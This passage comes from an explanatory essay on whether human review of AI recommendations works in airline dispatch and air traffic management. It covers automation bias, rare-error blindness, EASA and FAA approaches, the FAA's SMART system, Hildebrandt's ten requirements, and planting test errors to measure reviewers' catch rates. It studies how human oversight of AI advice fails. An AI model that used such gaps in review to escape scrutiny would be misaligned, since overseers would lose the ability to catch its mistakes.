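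There is less evidence from cockpits and control rooms. *LeRAAT* (2025) connected a language model to the flight simulator X-Plane and asked professional pilots to evaluate it. The initial evaluation explored whether the model's recommendations were relevant, not how often pilots would follow a wrong one. An airline would have to measure that rate with its own staff.

### What each kind of check costs

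Suppose the model answers the dispatch case with "Yes. The aircraft needs 2,450 m and 2,800 m is available." It links the penalty for the deferred item to the equipment list and the 2,800 m to the airport's published data. Thirty notices are in force. Assume, for illustration, that a person working without the model would need 15 seconds to read each notice, or seven and a half minutes in total, and another two and a half minutes to look up the deferred item and run the calculation. The model could then save up to ten minutes, less the time the person spends checking its answer.

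| What the dispatcher checks | Time | Share of the saving used up | Would it reveal the missing NOTAM? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The conclusion: is 2,450 less than 2,800? | 10 seconds | 2% | No |
| The cited passages: do both links support the figures? | 1 minute | 10% | No |
| The cited passages and eight notices that name the departure runway | 3 minutes | 30% | Yes, if the NOTAM is among the eight |
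| Everything, starting from the original notices | 10 minutes | 100% | Yes, unless the dispatcher overlooks it too |

A reviewer can catch bad arithmetic by checking the conclusion, and an outdated penalty or an unsupported figure by checking the passages. Neither check would catch the error here, because the sum is right and both passages are genuine. A dispatcher who redoes the calculation also has to start from the notices. Copying the model's 2,800 m into the performance software will give the same "Yes". The Melbourne pilots' cross-checks failed in the same way.

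A "No" is much easier to check than a "Yes", because the dispatcher only has to read the NOTAM it cites. Review therefore works best on "No" answers, which are the least likely to hurt anyone if they are wrong.

*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer to AI more as its output becomes harder to verify. Dispatchers who did so would mainly skip the ten-minute check, the only one in the table that doesn't depend on software to choose the notices. Physicians in the 2024 trial saved little time with the model, averaging 519 seconds per case compared with 565 without it. The 8% difference was not statistically significant.

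The full check makes sense if the airline wants fewer mistakes and doesn't need to save time. The dispatcher could read the notices and decide before seeing the model's answer, so that a "Yes" from the model couldn't influence the first reading. If the two disagreed, the dispatcher would check again.

### Why rarer errors can be harder to catch

Reviewers get less practice at catching errors as models improve. Suppose a dispatcher checks 8,000 flights a year and one flight in 100 has a critical notice. If the model misses 5% of those notices, the dispatcher encounters four errors a year. If it misses one in 1,000, the dispatcher encounters one about every twelve years.

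False suspicions also become more common relative to real errors as the model improves. A dispatcher who mistakenly doubts one correct answer in 200 will have about 40 false suspicions a year. That is ten for every wrong yes from the weaker model and about 500 for every wrong yes from the better one. The dispatcher learns from experience that doubting the model is almost always a waste of time.

Rarity can also affect perception. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had people look for tools in images resembling X-rayed luggage. Participants missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in 100 did. Reading notices is a different task, so the percentages don't apply directly, but a dispatcher is also looking for something that rarely appears.

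The experiments on AI advice included far more errors than an operator would tolerate. In the later part of the mammogram study, 30% of the suggestions were wrong, as was 25% of the advice in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*. Participants had frequent reasons to doubt the advice, so these studies may overestimate how well people catch rare mistakes.

A better model can still make the whole system safer. If the weaker model misses 5% of critical notices and dispatchers catch 60% of those misses, 2% of the notices go uncaught. If the better model misses 0.1% and dispatchers catch only 10% of those misses, 0.09% go uncaught. But an airline that still assumed a 60% catch rate would expect 0.04%, less than half the real figure.

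### What regulators and developers propose

EASA told a conference of aviation authorities in September 2026 that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough." It asks for a workable role, with training, alerts, and ways to override the system and recover from its mistakes. It also warns that people may trust a system too little as well as too much. It suggests that regulators ask whether the expected human role is realistic in both normal and abnormal operations. For a dispatch tool, they would ask how many notices a dispatcher can read when a storm has disrupted forty flights.

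Human override is one of five requirements that Grosvenor and colleagues draw from nuclear, aviation and space guidance. Another is an independent check on every consequential action, so they don't treat human override as a substitute for that check.

FOR-DEC AI, a cockpit aid from Kairós Aeroespacial, shares its name with a decision procedure that many pilots learn: facts, options, risks and benefits, decision, execution, check. According to Ryan, it organises operational information, compares options and identifies uncertainty, and the company intends the crew to be able to trace its reasoning. Showing uncertainty and several options could give pilots a reason to look further. But if the software leaves out a fact, a clear comparison of the remaining options may make pilots less likely to suspect the omission. EASA chose it as one of ten finalists from 50 submissions to its competition,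 and conference attendees voted for the winners, so reaching the final doesn't show how often crews catch its mistakes.

The FAA already uses AI recommendations to manage air traffic. It launched its SMART system around Washington, D.C., on 21 September 2026 and announced on 10 November that it was extending the system to all 22 US en route control centres. As Ryan reports in *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide* (2026), the system combines about 200 data streams to predict congestion. FAA specialists analyse its output and forward scheduling recommendations to a national command centre, which sends them to individual facilities. Local managers decide whether to follow them, and controllers remain responsible for keeping aircraft apart.

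SMART is probably prediction software that works mainly on structured data, not a language model. The FAA's fact sheet *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)* describes a planning layer that predicts traffic flows and conflicts from schedules, weather and airport capacity. The FAA's *MODERN SKIES* (2026), which announced the contract, describes the same functions and a companion system's predictive modelling. Neither mentions a language model. The contractor, Air Space Intelligence, previously built Flyways, a route-planning tool for airlines that Fortune (2021) described as a collection of linked machine-learning modules. SMART's record is therefore weak evidence of how well people review a language model's reading of a notice.

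A bad scheduling recommendation from SMART might delay a flight, but controllers would still separate the aircraft using radar and their own procedures, so they could prevent a collision without detecting the mistake. Ogozalek and Pawlyk (2026) report in *How the FAA wants to use artificial intelligence* that in May 2026, before the launch, a participant in the project described it as not focused on "safety critical functions". By November, the FAA had also used a component of SMART to monitor a test flight of SpaceX's Starship rocket, as Daleo (2026) reports in *Bedford*. A new use like this can change how much depends on the reviewers.

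The FAA reports that SMART had helped reroute 180 flights by early November, saving an average of ten minutes and nearly 80 gallons of fuel per flight. Those figures don't show how often reviewers rejected a recommendation or whether they were right to reject it. More than two dozen members of Congress had asked the FAA to suspend the system until it answered questions about safety evaluations, training and oversight. They had also asked for details of a planned 90-day evaluation. The FAA announced the system's national expansion 50 days after the launch, without addressing their questions about testing and training.

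Flyways has suggested routes to dispatchers at Alaska Airlines since 2021, and the dispatchers decide whether to use them. According to a manager there, dispatchers were sceptical until they saw results (Rose, 2026, *The FAA wants to reboot the nation's airspace*). In an early six-month trial, they accepted about a third of the suggestions, so they weren't approving everything automatically. Rejecting a suggested route is easier than rejecting a wrong "Yes", though, because the dispatcher can compare the route with the alternative.

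### Hildebrandt's ten requirements

Hildebrandt, a researcher at Norway's Institute for Energy Technology, approaches the problem through situation awareness, which means noticing what matters, understanding it and anticipating what comes next. In *Governing the Transition to Action* (2026), Hildebrandt argues that software must do something comparable to support an operator's awareness, and proposes ten requirements.

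| Requirement | What the system must do |
|---|---|
| Real-time perception | Keep its picture of the operation current |
| Structured comprehension | Combine data and expert knowledge into a coherent picture |
| Projection | Predict emerging risks and when they will matter |
| Temporal depth | Keep history from seconds to weeks |
| Transparency | Let operators inspect its state in a usable form |
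| Operator modelling | Estimate the operator's workload, attention and trust |
| Auditability | Record the path from data to output |
| Governed activation | Follow explicit rules on when to inform, recommend or act |
| Coherence between agents | Detect and resolve conflicts among its components |
| Self-monitoring | Recognise poor data, doubtful results and the limits of its competence |

Operator modelling and governed activation are the parts of Hildebrandt's design for simulated air traffic control that bear most directly on review. The software estimates the controller's workload from signs such as the number of aircraft in the sector, then decides whether to inform the controller, recommend something, mark the recommendation as urgent, or prepare an action for the controller to confirm. It never issues a command itself. A dispatch tool could similarly hold back minor messages when the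 dispatcher is busy, so that a doubtful runway notice stands out.

Hildebrandt rates a language model alone as failing eight of the ten requirements and minimally meeting the other two. Adding document retrieval partially supports four. Only a system of several agents with a knowledge graph can in principle meet all ten. But these ratings are of designs on paper, and Hildebrandt describes the requirements as "proposed rather than validated." Self-monitoring remains the hardest requirement to meet, because a system can't easily check its confidence during operations, when nobody yet knows the right answer. Agents that use the same model may also share its errors.

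Hildebrandt also warns that automation bias may do more harm than the model's advice does good if the model's accuracy is below some level. If dispatchers who miss 2% of critical notices stop reading them and rely on a model that misses 5%, the miss rate rises to 5%, even though a person still signs every release.

### When review works and when it only moves responsibility

Review is a safeguard when the dispatcher can reach the right answer without the model and has time to do so. The screen has to show the official notice feed, and the notices the model didn't use have to be as easy to open as the ones it cited. The dispatcher also needs regular practice without the tool and the authority to hold a flight without first proving that the model is wrong.

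The airline then has to measure whether review works. It could insert invented flights with a known wrong "Yes" into the dispatchers' queue, keep them separate from real releases, and count how many the dispatchers catch. Airport security services similarly add images of weapons to X-rays of real bags. If dispatchers caught 54 of 60 planted errors, the airline could reasonably claim a catch rate of about 90%, at least for errors of that kind. The planted errors would have to resemble the model's own, such as an omitted notice, because obvious errors, such as an impossible runway length, would inflate the catch rate. Planting errors also makes errors more common in the queue, which gives dispatchers a reason to keep looking.

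There is evidence that people check more carefully when they must answer for the result. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that students made fewer automation-bias errors when they were accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. A dispatcher's legal duty may therefore improve review somewhat by itself.

However, holding dispatchers accountable doesn't give them the time or information they need to catch errors. With 40 flights in a shift, checking everything from the original notices would take 6 hours and 40 minutes, while checking the citations and the runway notices would take two hours. If the airline's staffing allows one minute per flight, dispatchers can check only what the model cites. Their signatures would then make them responsible for notices the model missed and they had no realistic chance of finding.
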